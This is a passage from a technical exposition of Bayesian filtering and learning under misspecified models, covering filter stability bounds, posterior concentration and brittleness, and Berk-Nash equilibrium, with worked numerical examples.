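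Running a filter with a wrong model is equivalent to running the correct filter and adding a small error to its belief after every step. Each error acts as a wrong starting belief for the rest of the run. If the effect of a wrong starting belief decays exponentially under the correct filter, the effect of each error decays at the same rate, so the total error stays bounded.

They illustrate the argument with a simplified filter that runs in continuous time. Let the wrong model push the belief off course at a rate of at most k, and suppose that a displacement made at time s has shrunk to at most c · e^(−λ(t−s)) of its size by time t. Adding up all the displacements gives

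error at time t ≤ ∫ k · c · e^(−λ(t−s)) ds ≤ k · c / λ

where the integral runs from 0 to t. With k = 0.01 per hour, c = 1 and λ = 0.1 per hour, the error never exceeds 0.1. Without forgetting, the bound would be 0.01 · t, which reaches 1 after a hundred hours. This is the continuous-time counterpart of the bound ε / (1 − C), and other authors had already used the same reasoning in discrete time.

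The theorem itself concerns a hidden state that jumps between finitely many values, while a sensor reports some function of the state plus white noise. The filter may have the wrong starting belief, the wrong jump rates and the wrong observation function, all at once. Chigansky and van Handel assume that every state can jump directly to every other, in reality and in the model, and that neither starting belief rules out any state. The expected squared distance between the wrong belief and the correct one is then, at all times, at most

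C₁ · (error in starting belief) + C₂ · (error in observation function) + C₃ · (error in jump rates)

In the long run the first term drops out.

The left-hand side is a squared distance, so reducing the model's error by a factor of 100 reduces the bound on the distance by only a factor of about 10. The theorem shows that a good enough model will keep the belief as close to the correct one as desired, forever, but it gives no values for the three constants, so an engineer cannot use it to calculate how good the model has to be.

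The case of a wrong observation function was the hardest to prove. An error's effect on later beliefs depends on the observations made in between, and the usual calculus for random processes doesn't allow quantities that depend on the future, so Chigansky and van Handel had to use an extension that does.

### What an update does to the gap between two beliefs

González and colleagues give an explicit bound for discrete time. (Demirci and Yüksel pointed out an error in an earlier version of the paper, so the latest version is the one to use.) The paper compares two filters that receive the same observations from the true system. One has the correct model. The other may have the wrong starting belief and the wrong dynamics, but its observation model is correct, so both filters use the same rule to update on each observation.

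The prediction step is simple. If the true dynamics shrink distances by a factor ‖K‖, which is never above 1, then

distance after prediction ≤ ‖K‖ · (distance before) + ε

Here ε is the largest possible total variation distance between the two models' predictions when both start from the same belief. In the machine example, suppose the wrong model uses 0.88 instead of 0.9 for the probability that a healthy machine stays healthy, and 0.21 instead of 0.2 for the probability of repair. The predictions differ most when the machine is known to be healthy, so ε is 0.02.

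The update is harder because one surprising observation can greatly increase the distance. In the earlier alarm example, the learners put the probability of a fault at 1% and 0.1%, and the alarm raised the distance between their beliefs from 0.009 to 0.41. But suppose the first learner is right, and the alarm sounds 90% of the time with a fault and 0.9% of the time without one. It then sounds less than 2% of the time overall, and when it doesn't sound, the distance falls to about 0.001. The average distance after the update is 0.0083, slightly less than the 0.009 before it.

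With only two hidden states, in fact, an update can never increase the average distance. Let q be the wrong learner's probability of a fault, and let g₁(y) and g₀(y) be the probabilities of observation y with and without a fault. A short calculation with Bayes' rule shows that the update multiplies the average distance by

Σ 1 / ( q/g₀(y) + (1 − q)/g₁(y) )

where the sum runs over all observations y. Each term is a weighted harmonic mean of the two likelihoods, so it is at most their weighted arithmetic mean, q · g₀(y) + (1 − q) · g₁(y). Those arithmetic means add up to 1.

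With three states this is no longer true. Suppose the machine can have fault B or fault C, and the correct belief is 98% healthy and 2% fault C. The wrong belief is 98% healthy and 2% fault B, so the distance is 0.02. A lamp shows red or green with equal probability if the machine is healthy, but nearly always red with fault B and green with fault C. If it shows red, the correct belief moves to almost 100% healthy, while the wrong one puts 3.9% on fault B. If it shows green, the wrong belief moves to almost 100% healthy, while the correct one puts 3.9% on fault C. Either way, the distance nearly doubles to 0.039.

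On average, an update can at most double the distance between two beliefs. By the standard bound, the average distance after an update is at most the distance before it plus the distance between the distributions the two beliefs predict for the next observation. The second distance cannot exceed the first, because both learners use the same observation model. However, if we assume that every update doubles the error, we can guarantee that errors shrink only if the dynamics more than halve them at every prediction. The machine's factor of 0.7 is too large for that. Most updates do much better than doubling, and even the lamp's updates cannot keep doubling the error. If the machine is healthy, the lamp will sooner or later show both colours and rule out both faults.

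González and colleagues replace the inequality with an exact equation, which they call a balance identity:

average distance after = distance before + covariance − remainder

Computing the two new terms requires sorting the hidden states into those the wrong belief underrates, meaning it gives them less probability than the correct belief does, and the rest. The remainder comes from states that move from one group to the other in the update. It is never negative, so it can only reduce the distance. The covariance is between two quantities that vary with the observation: how much more likely the wrong belief made that observation than the correct belief did, and how much probability the updated wrong belief gives to the states it still underrates.

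With the lamp, the wrong belief gives red a slightly higher probability than the correct belief does. After red, it gives "healthy" a probability of 96%, which is too low. After green, the only state whose probability is too low is fault C, at almost zero. Both quantities are therefore higher after red than after green, and their covariance is 0.019. The remainder is zero, so the distance increases from 0.02 to 0.039.

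For Gaussian beliefs about a single variable, the covariance is zero or negative whenever the wrong prediction has at least as large a variance as the correct one, regardless of the means, and an update then never increases the average distance. González and colleagues calculate an example in which the correct prediction has mean 0 and variance 1, the sensor noise has variance 1, and the wrong prediction has mean 2. An update reduces the average distance by 0.26 if the wrong variance is 2 and by only 0.02 if it is 0.25, but increases the distance by 0.004 if it is 0.1. This agrees with Nishimura's finding that it is safer to overstate the variances in a Kalman filter than to understate them, although in this example even a fourfold understatement does not increase the average distance.

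### The long-run bound

Suppose that no update increases the expected distance between the wrong belief and the correct one, and let C be the largest factor by which any prediction and update together multiply that distance. If C is below 1, the recursion from the first section applies, and the expected distance is eventually at most ε / (1 − C). With ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.1 when C = 0.9. When C = 0.99, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because the distance can never exceed 1.

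The machine meets these conditions with any sensor because it has only two hidden states. C is at most 0.7 and ε is 0.02, so the wrong belief stays within 0.067 of the correct one on average. With a useless sensor, the correct belief settles at 66.7% healthy and the wrong one at 63.6%, a gap of 0.03. If the machine changed more slowly, staying healthy with probability 0.99 and getting repaired with probability 0.02, the prediction factor would be 0.97 and the same ε would give a bound of 0.67. A small error per step is more dangerous in a slow system because it has longer to accumulate.

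González and colleagues also allow some updates to increase the distance. Each of these multiplies the bound by up to two, and the two filters still forget their starting beliefs if the contraction from the other steps outweighs this. Another version of the result covers a model that keeps improving. The distance between the wrong belief and the correct one goes to zero if the model's errors shrink fast enough to have a finite sum over all time, no update increases the expected distance given the data so far, and the contraction does not fade away. Only the disagreement between the two models along the path of the correct filter counts.

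Errors from approximate computation can accumulate in the same way even when the model is right. Wang and Gorodetsky's bound for this case keeps growing because it must hold for every possible sequence of observations, including one with an alarm at every step. If each update could multiply the error by 1.5 and each approximation added 0.001, the bound would pass 1 after 16 steps. González and colleagues get a bound that does not keep growing because they average over the observations that the true system produces, in which alarms are rare. Their guarantee therefore holds only on average, and the error on an unlucky run may far exceed the bound.

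### The cost of acting on a wrong belief

A controller chooses actions based on its belief, so a wrong belief should be judged by how much it raises the cost of those actions. The standard setting is the partially observed Markov decision process, in which the controller receives a noisy observation at each step, picks an action, and incurs a cost that depends on the action and the hidden state. *Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control* (Demirci, Kara and Yüksel, 2025) bounds the extra cost caused by a model that can be wrong about the sensor as well as the dynamics.

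The Wasserstein distance measures the error in belief here. It is the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into another. If one filter is certain of −18 degrees and another is certain of −17.9, they are 1 apart in total variation, which is the maximum, but only 0.1 degrees apart in Wasserstein distance. The Wasserstein distance suits a controller better, since an error of a tenth of a degree usually does little harm.

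The belief error again has a long-run bound of the form ε / (1 − C), with both quantities now in Wasserstein terms. One sufficient condition for C to be below 1 is

τ · (1 + 2s) < 1

where τ is the largest total variation distance between the next-state distributions from any two states under the same action, and s is the same for the sensor's readings. The condition becomes harder to meet as the sensor improves, because it counts every informative reading as a possible amplifier of errors and gives it no credit for correcting them. With a perfect sensor, τ would have to be below a third. The machine has τ = 0.7 and fails for any sensor with s above 0.21, although we have just seen that its updates never increase the average distance. So failing the condition does not show that the belief error will grow.

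Demirci and colleagues separate two ways of using a wrong model. In one, the controller knows the true model and keeps a correct belief, but follows a policy that somebody designed for the wrong model. In the other, it also computes its belief with the wrong model, as it must if that is the only model it has. Suppose that moving the state by one unit changes the cost by at most 1, and that C is the same for the true and the wrong model. Their bounds on the extra average cost per step then simplify to these multiples of the model error:

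| C | Wrong policy, correct belief: 2/(1 − C) | Wrong policy and wrong belief: 2/(1 − C) + 2/(1 − C)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4 | 12 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 60 |
| 0.90 | 20 | 220 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 840 |

These are upper bounds, and the real loss may be far smaller. The second bound grows much faster than the first as forgetting slows down, because errors in the belief accumulate and each can lead to bad actions for many steps.

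A wrong prior does not appear in the table because it does not affect the long-run average cost if the controller forgets it. If the controller discounts future costs, a term for the prior error returns, because early mistakes add to the discounted cost even if the filter later forgets them. Discounting also relaxes the requirement on forgetting. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the bound holds for C up to about 1.1, because discounting shrinks the cost of later errors faster than the errors grow.

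### When a nearly correct model is not good enough

All these guarantees depend on how the error is measured. Earlier work by Kara and Yüksel on wrong priors gives a counterexample in which the priors converge weakly to the true one but the cost does not converge. Weak convergence means that the average of every bounded continuous function converges.

In a simple case of this kind, a part comes in two equally common types. Type A always lies at position 1/n and type B at position 0. A sensor measures the position exactly, and the controller must pick the tool that fits the type. For every n, the sensor reveals the type, so the controller always picks the right tool. As n grows, the prior converges weakly to one in which both types lie at 0. Under that prior, the sensor reveals nothing about the type, and the controller picks the wrong tool half the time.

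The discontinuity disappears if the sensor has some Gaussian noise, because the readings from 0 and 1/n are then nearly indistinguishable when n is large. For a similar reason, Demirci and colleagues measure errors in the sensor model by total variation, and they give counterexamples showing that their bounds fail with a weaker measure of error. Two sensors whose readings never differ by more than a thousandth of a degree can carry completely different information if that small difference depends on the hidden state.

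For errors in the dynamics, the weaker measure, Wasserstein distance, can be enough. This matters because designers often make the model wrong on purpose, replacing a continuous state with a finite grid to save computation. However fine the grid, the model's error in total variation is as large as possible, since the model puts all its probability on points to which the true distribution usually gives none. Its error in Wasserstein distance shrinks in proportion to the width of the grid's cells. If the sensor's behaviour also varies smoothly with the state, the bound on lost performance shrinks as the cells get narrower.

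### What the bounds leave out

A belief that is close to the one computed with the correct model may still be far from the truth. With a useless sensor, the machine's operator can be within 0.067 of the belief computed with the correct model and still have only about a two-in-three chance of being right about the machine.

The quantities in the bounds are also hard to find, because calculating ε requires the true dynamics. González and colleagues point out that one can estimate the covariance and remainder terms by simulation only if both models are available. In practice, a designer can list plausible true systems and compute the worst case among them, but the result is a guarantee only if the real system is on the list.

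Sometimes ε is known but too large for the bound to be useful. Suppose that, as in the earlier example, the state grows by 1% per step while the model holds it constant, and that both have noise with a standard deviation of 1. The total variation distance between the two predictions is 0.04 from x = 10, 0.38 from x = 100, and almost 1 from x = 1,000. ε is the largest distance over all x, which is 1, so the bound is vacuous. The version that counts only disagreement along the correct filter's path can still be informative if something keeps x small, but nothing does in an unstable system.

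Many filters track an unknown constant, such as a sensor's offset or a vehicle's mass, along with the moving state. Prediction leaves the constant unchanged, so two learners who are certain of different values stay at distance 1, and ‖K‖ is 1. Any forgetting has to come from the data, and it usually slows down as data accumulate. The running mean in the last section forgot its starting point in this way, but its error from the drift still grew without limit. Stability alone therefore doesn't bound the error from a wrong model, and the filter also has to keep forgetting at a steady rate. Adding process noise to the constant would achieve this, but the filter would then never settle on a value, even if the quantity really is constant.

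## Where do beliefs settle when no hypothesis is true?

A learner estimating a constant, unlike one tracking a moving state, should settle. If its model is right, its belief normally settles on the true value. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that if the model is wrong, then under certain conditions the belief ends up confined to the best-fitting hypotheses, the ones with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, extend this result from learners that only observe to learners whose actions affect the data, which is the setting of Berk-Nash equilibrium in the next section.

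### Why the best fit wins

Suppose the observations are independent draws from a distribution p, and the learner has two hypotheses, p₁ and p₂. Each observation y multiplies the odds between them by p₁(y) / p₂(y), so it adds the logarithm of that ratio to the log-odds. The average amount added is

Σ p(y) · log( p₁(y) / p₂(y) ) = D(p ‖ p₂) − D(p ‖ p₁)

By the law of large numbers, the log-odds divided by the number of observations approach this average. If p₁ has the smaller divergence, the average is positive, so the log-odds grow without limit and the weight on p₂ shrinks exponentially. The prior only determines where the log-odds start.

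A learner watches flips of a fair coin and starts with equal weight on two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.3 and that it is 0.6. Each head adds log(0.6/0.3) = 0.693 to the log-odds in favour of 0.6, and each tail adds log(0.4/0.7) = −0.560, so the average change is 0.067 per flip. After 100 flips the log-odds are about 6.7 on average, which corresponds to odds of roughly 800 to 1.

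Luck matters at first, because a single flip moves the log-odds by about ten times the average drift. About one learner in seven still favours 0.3 after 100 flips, but fewer than one in 2,000 do after 1,000.

The learner's forecasts get worse as it becomes certain. Before the first flip, it averages the two hypotheses and gives heads a probability of 0.45, which loses 0.005 per flip compared with forecasting the true probability. Once certain of 0.6, it loses 0.020 per flip. An average of wrong hypotheses can predict better than any one of them, but the learner weights each hypothesis only by how well it fits by itself. As Wu and Martin (2020) explain in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, Grünwald and van Ommen connect a failure of Bayesian learning to this effect. A later section describes their regression experiments.

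With a continuum of hypotheses, no single hypothesis has positive weight, so the proofs have to compare neighbourhoods of hypotheses. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which the belief narrows to a single point. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) treats models with infinitely many parameters. In these models, the belief narrows at a rate that depends on how much prior weight lies near the best-fitting hypotheses and on how many distinguishable hypotheses the model contains.

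The best-fitting hypothesis can still be useless for a particular question. If a learner fits a Gaussian distribution with unknown mean and variance to data that are not Gaussian, its belief settles on the true mean and variance. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, calculate that the Gaussian probability of a deviation of six standard deviations can still be too low by a factor of 14 million. They acknowledge that data from this extreme case would look obviously non-Gaussian. But a distribution with a Gaussian-looking middle and fatter tails might go unnoticed for a long time, even though disasters fall in the tails.

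### When two hypotheses tie

Now suppose the hypotheses are 0.4 and 0.6 and the coin is still fair. A head adds 0.405 to the log-odds in favour of 0.6 and a tail subtracts the same amount, so the log-odds follow a random walk that starts at zero and has no drift. The walk returns to zero infinitely often, but its typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of flips. After 10,000 flips, log-odds of 40 in either direction are ordinary, and they correspond to odds of more than 10¹⁷ to 1.

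So the learner is nearly always almost certain of one hypothesis, but it keeps switching between the two. The probability that it is less than 99% sure of either hypothesis is 73% after 100 flips, 9% after 10,000 and 0.9% after a million. The switches also become rarer. In a long run of flips, there is about a 41% chance that one hypothesis has been ahead more than 90% of the time, in which case an observer would naturally conclude that the belief had converged.

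Berk's theorem guarantees only that the belief concentrates on the set of best-fitting hypotheses. This set may have several members, and Berk gives an example in which the belief never converges within it. If the model is correct, the standard result is that the set contains only the true value and the belief converges to it.

The tie is also fragile. If the learner has 0.61 instead of 0.6, the belief drifts towards 0.4 by an average of 0.004 per flip and eventually settles there. With 0.59, it settles on 0.59. The accumulated drift towards 0.4 takes nearly 40,000 flips to become twice as large as the random fluctuations, so the two cases look alike for a long time.

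### A spread that does not match the error

Even when the belief narrows to a single best-fitting value, its width can be wrong. A 95% credible interval is an interval that holds 95% of the belief. If the model is correct and there are enough data, this interval will contain the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) proves that when the model is wrong, the interval does not in general contain even the best-fitting value 95% of the time.

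Their example is a learner who wants to know the mean of some readings and assumes that the readings have a standard deviation of 1. After n readings, the belief is approximately Gaussian, centred on the average reading, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. If the true standard deviation is σ, the average reading actually varies by σ/√n from one experiment to the next. The 95% interval then contains the true mean with the following probability:

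| True standard deviation σ | How often the 95% interval is right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.99% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 10 | 16% |

The table omits the number of readings because more data shrink the interval and the error at the same rate. A learner whose interval is right half the time after 100 readings will still be right half the time after a million.

In general, let V be the curvature of the KL divergence at its minimum, which measures how quickly the fit worsens as the parameter moves away. Let J be the variance of the slope of the log-likelihood for a single observation, which measures how noisy the evidence is. For a single parameter,

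- variance of the belief: 1 / (n · V)
- variance of the estimate's actual error: J / (n · V²)

When the model is correct, J equals V and the two expressions agree. In the example, V is 1 and J is σ². With several parameters, the second expression becomes V⁻¹ J V⁻¹ / n, which statisticians call the sandwich formula. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for models with several layers of unknowns, where the intervals can be too narrow or too wide depending on the true distribution.

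A statistician can estimate J and V from the data and use the sandwich formula to build an interval with the right coverage for the best-fitting value. This corrects only the interval's width. If a thermometer reads 5 degrees high, a 95% interval will contain a value 5 degrees above the true temperature 95% of the time.

### Data that depend on each other

The argument from average drift relied on independent observations. Earlier work in the tradition of Lorraine Schwartz did too, and also assumed that the truth was among the hypotheses, that the prior gave some weight to every KL neighbourhood of the truth, and that the hypothesis class was not too flexible. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, drops the assumptions that observations are independent and that some hypothesis is true. He replaces the KL divergence of a single observation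 with the long-run KL divergence per observation, and belief then concentrates on the hypotheses for which this rate is lowest.

His main condition is that, for each hypothesis, the average log-likelihood lost per observation approaches a fixed limit. The other conditions restrict the prior. Roughly, hypotheses that are still far from their limit after t observations may have only an exponentially small share of the prior weight, since otherwise some of them could by chance keep more posterior weight than better hypotheses.

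Suppose our fair coin is sticky and repeats its last result 90% of the time. Half the flips are still heads in the long run, so the belief still drifts away from 0.3 at an average of 0.067 per flip and settles on 0.6. But because the flips come in runs, the learner needs about nine times as many to reach the same reliability. A learner who estimates the probability of heads while assuming independent flips will also report a 95% interval that is three times too narrow and contains the true value only about 49% of the time.

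The condition can fail if the coin's bias keeps changing. Suppose it lands heads 80% of the time for a stretch, then 20% for a stretch ten times as long, then 80% again for ten times as long as that, and so on. The share of heads so far swings between about 0.75 and 0.25 and never approaches a limit, so the belief swings between 0.6 and 0.3 forever.

With the same coin, such a learner is slow to recover from a change. After 1,000 flips with 80% heads, the log-odds in favour of 0.6 are about 443. When the coin changes, each flip reduces them by about 0.31 on average, so the learner needs about 1,430 flips to return to even odds. After 10,000 flips, it would need about 14,300. Recovery time grows with the amount of data the learner has already seen, so no fixed recovery deadline can hold.

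### How far a small error can move the conclusions

In problems about coins, a nearly right model often leads to a nearly right belief. Owhadi and colleagues imagine a bag with 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads. If someone draws a coin and flips ten heads in a row, the probability that it is the always-heads coin is 91%. Now suppose the other 101 coins land heads only 49% of the time, but the learner thinks they are fair and that the bag holds only 100 coins in total. The learner still calculates 91%, and the correct probability is 93%.

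Continuous data are different, because a tiny change to a hypothesis can greatly change the resulting belief. Suppose a bearing is either sound or worn, with equal probability, and a sensor measures its vibration on a scale from 0 to 1, to six decimal places. Readings near 0.5 are equally likely under both hypotheses, so a reading of 0.500000 leaves the belief at 50%. If we change the "sound" hypothesis so that readings within half a millionth of 0.5 are a billion times less likely, no event's probability changes by more than about one in a million, but the same reading now makes the odds a billion to one that the bearing is worn.

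Owhadi and colleagues give an example in which a tiny gap in the model moves the estimated mean of an unknown distribution from 0.5 to nearly 1 after a single reading of 0.5. They call this extreme sensitivity "brittleness" and prove two theorems about it.

In the first theorem, a learner has a prior over hypotheses and estimates a quantity that depends on the true distribution. If the readings are precise enough, some models within a distance α of the learner's own give a posterior estimate as high as any value the original prior allowed, and others give one as low as any it allowed. The distance can be total variation or the Prokhorov metric, which also counts two distributions as close if they differ by small shifts in the outcomes. The result holds for any such quantity, any α above zero, and any readings, however many there are. The required precision depends on α but not on the amount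 of data. The main condition is that the largest probability any hypothesis gives to a small interval goes to zero as the interval shrinks, which most models of continuous data satisfy.

The second theorem concerns a learner who knows only finitely many things about the prior. *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2018) considers an unknown distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 and fixes the prior only for its first k moments (the averages of x, x² and so on up to xᵏ). Many full priors fit this description. However large k is, if the readings are precise enough, the estimated mean can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on which of these priors the learner uses.

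They argue that a learner can't learn without being sensitive. If every hypothesis gives the data the same probability, the posterior equals the prior, so the learner is perfectly robust but learns nothing. In one of their examples, the highest prior probability of some event is 0.5. If each hypothesis can make the whole data set at most twice and at least half as likely as a reference distribution does, the highest posterior probability is 0.8. With a factor of ten instead of two, it is 0.99. If the hypotheses can differ from the reference by only 1% on each reading, the differences multiply, and after 100 readings the highest posterior probability is 0.88.

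### Replies to the brittleness theorems

One objection is that the worst models have their gaps exactly where the data fell, and nobody could have placed them there before seeing the data. Owhadi and colleagues reply that the worst case in any sensitivity analysis depends on the data, so the objection would rule out all such analyses. But they concede that these worst cases are not the only measure of robustness.

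The effect of a small model error is much smaller when averaged over the data. If the readings come from the original model, changing the model by a millionth in total variation changes the belief after one reading by at most two millionths on average. The same reasoning shows that a filter's update at most doubles the distance between two beliefs on average. After 1,000 readings the bound is two thousandths, and only after half a million does it stop ruling anything out. So a small error is dangerous mainly when something makes the data fall where the error is, or when there are a great many readings.

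Another reply is that total variation is the wrong distance to use, because it doesn't reflect how badly a model misjudges a rare event, and that error can determine the long-run belief. Suppose a sensor has a glitch once in a million readings. Hypothesis A is exactly right except that it gives the glitch a probability of zero, while hypothesis B is wrong about everything else but allows the glitch. A is within a millionth of the truth in total variation, yet the first glitch eliminates it and leaves the learner certain of B. A is infinitely far from the truth in KL divergence. If A gave the glitch a probability of even one in a trillion, its divergence would be 0.000013, far smaller than B's, and the learner would settle on A.

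If the best-fitting hypothesis has a KL divergence of ε, its predictions are within √(ε/2) of the truth in total variation, by Pinsker's inequality. For the fair coin and the 0.6 hypothesis, this bound is 0.101, and the actual distance is 0.1. A learner to whom Berk's theorem applies will therefore predict well in the long run if some hypothesis has a small KL divergence.

But measuring errors by KL divergence does not remove all the sensitivity. The gap in the bearing example amounts to only 0.00002 in KL divergence, because so few readings fall into it. Owhadi and colleagues also cite Gustafson and Wasserman's result that sensitivity to small KL changes grows without limit as data accumulate. The guarantee for long-run predictions therefore does not ensure that a particular posterior is insensitive to small changes.

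The precision of the data also matters. If a learner fixes only the first moment and a reading is precise to about one part in a million, a formula from Owhadi and colleagues shows that some admissible prior pushes the estimated mean above 0.9. With ten moments fixed, the same formula gives a required precision of about 10⁻⁴⁴, which no instrument has. Owhadi and colleagues accept that this brittleness seems to disappear at a fixed precision once the learner specifies enough moments, and they suggest using coarser models when information is limited.

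The coarsened posterior, proposed by Miller and Dunson in 2019, applies a similar idea to the data. The learner conditions on the model having produced data close to the readings, rather than on the exact readings. If the bearing's reading only has to be within 0.005 of 0.5, the gap removes a ten-thousandth of the relevant probability and the belief hardly changes. In a common version, this roughly amounts to raising the likelihood to the power c / (c + n) after n observations, so the data never count for more than c observations.

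With c = 100, the learner choosing between 0.3 and 0.6 never goes much beyond odds of 800 to 1. For the learner choosing between 0.4 and 0.6, the typical odds after 10,000 flips are only about 3 to 2, and they return to even as the flips continue, so its forecast stays close to the correct 0.5. The drawback is that a learner with a correct model can't become more certain than 100 observations would justify.

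### Explanations that predict the same data

A belief can predict well and still be wrong about the reasons. In many models, different parameter values give the same distribution of data. Statisticians call these models singular. Examples include neural networks and mixtures of several populations. Berk's theorem shows only that the belief concentrates on the best-fitting values. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, works out which of these values the belief favours.

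His main example is a worker with disappointing results. Two measures of her work both average zero. In her model, the first should average q(c − d) and the second q(q − c), where q is her ability and c is how favourable her circumstances are, both between 0 and 1, and d is a known threshold. Two explanations fit perfectly. Either she has no ability, so q = 0 and c can be anything, or q and c both equal d.

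After t observations, the belief is spread over the parameter values whose divergence is within about 1/t of the minimum. These values form a strip about 1/√t wide around q = 0 and a disc with an area of about 1/t around the point q = c = d. The strip shrinks more slowly, so the odds in favour of "no ability" grow like √t. After 10,000 observations the odds are on the order of 100 to 1, even though the two explanations have predicted equally well throughout.

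Jin then modifies the example so that an arbitrarily small error in the model reverses the long-run belief. In one version, the first two averages become q(c − d)³ and q(q − c)³. Under the model, a third measure averages −q²(q − c)², which is never positive. Its true average is τ. If τ is zero, the model is correct. The region of parameter values near q = c = d that fit almost perfectly now shrinks like t^(−5/12), more slowly than the strip's t^(−1/2), and the worker comes to blame her circumstances. If τ is slightly positive, a mismatch between q and c hurts the fit much more, so the region shrinks like t^(−2/3), faster than the strip, and she comes to blame herself. The best-fitting values are the same whether τ is zero or slightly positive.

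The reversal is slow, however. Up to constant factors, the odds grow like t^(1/12) when τ is zero and like t^(1/6) when it is positive, so a million observations multiply them by about 3 in the first case and 10 in the second. A small τ has little effect until t reaches roughly 1/τ², which is a million observations for τ = 0.001. The discontinuity appears in the limit, but a learner with a modest amount of data would see a gradual change.

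In the original example, the worker can reach a false conclusion even with a correct model. Suppose the coincidence is the true explanation, so that she is able and her circumstances are exactly at the threshold. Her prior has positive density at the truth, yet she still becomes almost certain that she has no ability. Other learners with the same model and different smooth priors will reach the same conclusion, because their priors change the odds only by a constant factor. The learning is stable, since their beliefs converge and they come to agree, but this is no evidence that they are right. More of the same data cannot correct them, because both explanations predict those data equally well.

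## What changes when the learner's actions decide what it observes?

In the last section, the learner's beliefs had no effect on how the coins landed. But many learners are in a closed loop, where their actions influence the data they later receive. For example, a shop that charges high prices learns how customers respond to high prices. The best-fitting hypothesis then depends on the learner's actions, which depend on the hypothesis it believes.

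Esponda and Pouzo's *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2016) gives an example based on a story by Tversky and Kahneman. An instructor watches a student perform, chooses between praise and criticism, and then watches the student perform again. The two performances are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so his comments have no effect. But he believes that the second performance equals the first plus the effect of his comment plus noise. His model leaves out regression to the mean, the tendency of ordinary results to follow extreme ones.

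Suppose he begins by praising every above-average performance and criticising the rest. The students he criticises average −0.8 and then average 0 the next time, so the best-fitting effect of criticism is +0.8. By the same reasoning, the best-fitting effect of praise is −0.8. He therefore starts to criticise some good performances too. He dislikes criticising a performance of s above average as much as he dislikes a drop of 2s in the student's next score, so the difference of 1.6 between the two effects makes criticism worthwhile up to s = 0.8.

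But his new behaviour changes the data. The performances he criticises now include some decent ones, so criticism appears to help less. He praises only the very best, which are followed by larger drops on average, so praise appears to do more harm. His cutoff settles at 0.88, and he criticises the 81% of performances that fall below it. He then estimates that criticism adds 0.33 and praise subtracts 1.43, a difference of 1.76, which is just enough to justify the cutoff.

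### Berk-Nash equilibrium

The instructor has reached what Esponda and Pouzo call a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Let σ(a) be the share of the time that the learner takes action a, let Q(· | a) be the true distribution of what it then observes, and let Q_h(· | a) be the distribution according to hypothesis h. The behaviour σ is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if there is a belief such that

- every action the learner uses is optimal given the belief, and
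- the belief puts all its weight on hypotheses that minimise Σ σ(a) · D( Q(· | a) ‖ Q_h(· | a) ).

The second condition applies Berk's theorem but weights each action's KL divergence by how often the learner takes that action. With several players, each must satisfy both conditions given how the others behave.

Esponda and Pouzo prove that if behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium. The converse does not hold, because some equilibria cannot be reached from any ordinary prior. But they prove a partial converse, that behaviour can converge to any given equilibrium if players are short-sighted and make optimisation mistakes that vanish over time.

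When the model is correct, a Berk-Nash equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium if the data can identify the truth, and a self-confirming equilibrium if they can't. In a self-confirming equilibrium, the learner is right about the consequences of what it does but may be wrong about actions it never tries, so experimenting more could correct it. The instructor, by contrast, uses both praise and criticism every day, and no amount of experience with either will correct him as long as he leaves out regression to the mean.

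The definition also extends to problems in which actions change a state, such as a saver's wealth. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (Ghosh, 2025) uses this version and derives an upper bound on the learner's long-run loss from using the wrong model.

### When no single action is an equilibrium

A learner's behaviour may not converge. Suppose a monopolist can charge a price of 2 or 4, and true sales are 9 − 2 × price, plus noise. He underestimates how strongly customers react to price, and thinks sales are either 8 − price (strong demand) or 4 − price (weak demand).

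| Price | True average sales | Prediction if demand is strong | Prediction if demand is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0 |

If the monopolist believes demand is strong, he charges 4, expecting revenue of 16 instead of 12. He then sells 1 unit on average, which is closer to the prediction for weak demand. When he believes demand is weak, he charges 2 and sells 5 units, which is closer to the prediction for strong demand. Each belief leads to a price that produces evidence against it, so neither price is an equilibrium on its own. Nyarko's *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles* (1991) showed that the cycle can go on forever for a monopolist of this kind.

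There is an equilibrium in which the monopolist charges each price half the time. The two hypotheses then fit equally well, and if he assigns each a 50% probability, he expects the same revenue from both prices. Even if he never deliberately randomises, the frequency of his prices can approach this equilibrium. Esponda and colleagues track the frequency of past actions and show that the belief eventually concentrates on the hypotheses that best fit this frequency. In some of Nyarko's examples, the action keeps changing but its frequency converges. Esponda and colleagues also give examples in which the frequency does not converge. In our example it converges to a half, so the monopolist earns 7 on average, although he could earn 10 by always charging 2.

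Esponda and Pouzo later introduced a weaker concept, Berk-Nash rationalizability, to cover such cycles. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models. A set of actions is self-justifying if each action in it is optimal under some belief that best fits the data from some mix of actions in the set. An action is rationalizable if it belongs to a self-justifying set. One can find all rationalizable actions by starting with every possible action and repeatedly deleting those that are not optimal under any belief that best fits the data from some mix of the remaining actions. Both of the monopolist's prices are rationalizable.

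Under suitable conditions, every action that a Bayesian learner keeps returning to is rationalizable. This theorem can rule out actions that aren't rationalizable, but it doesn't show that the learner will keep returning to every action that is.

### Which equilibria can last

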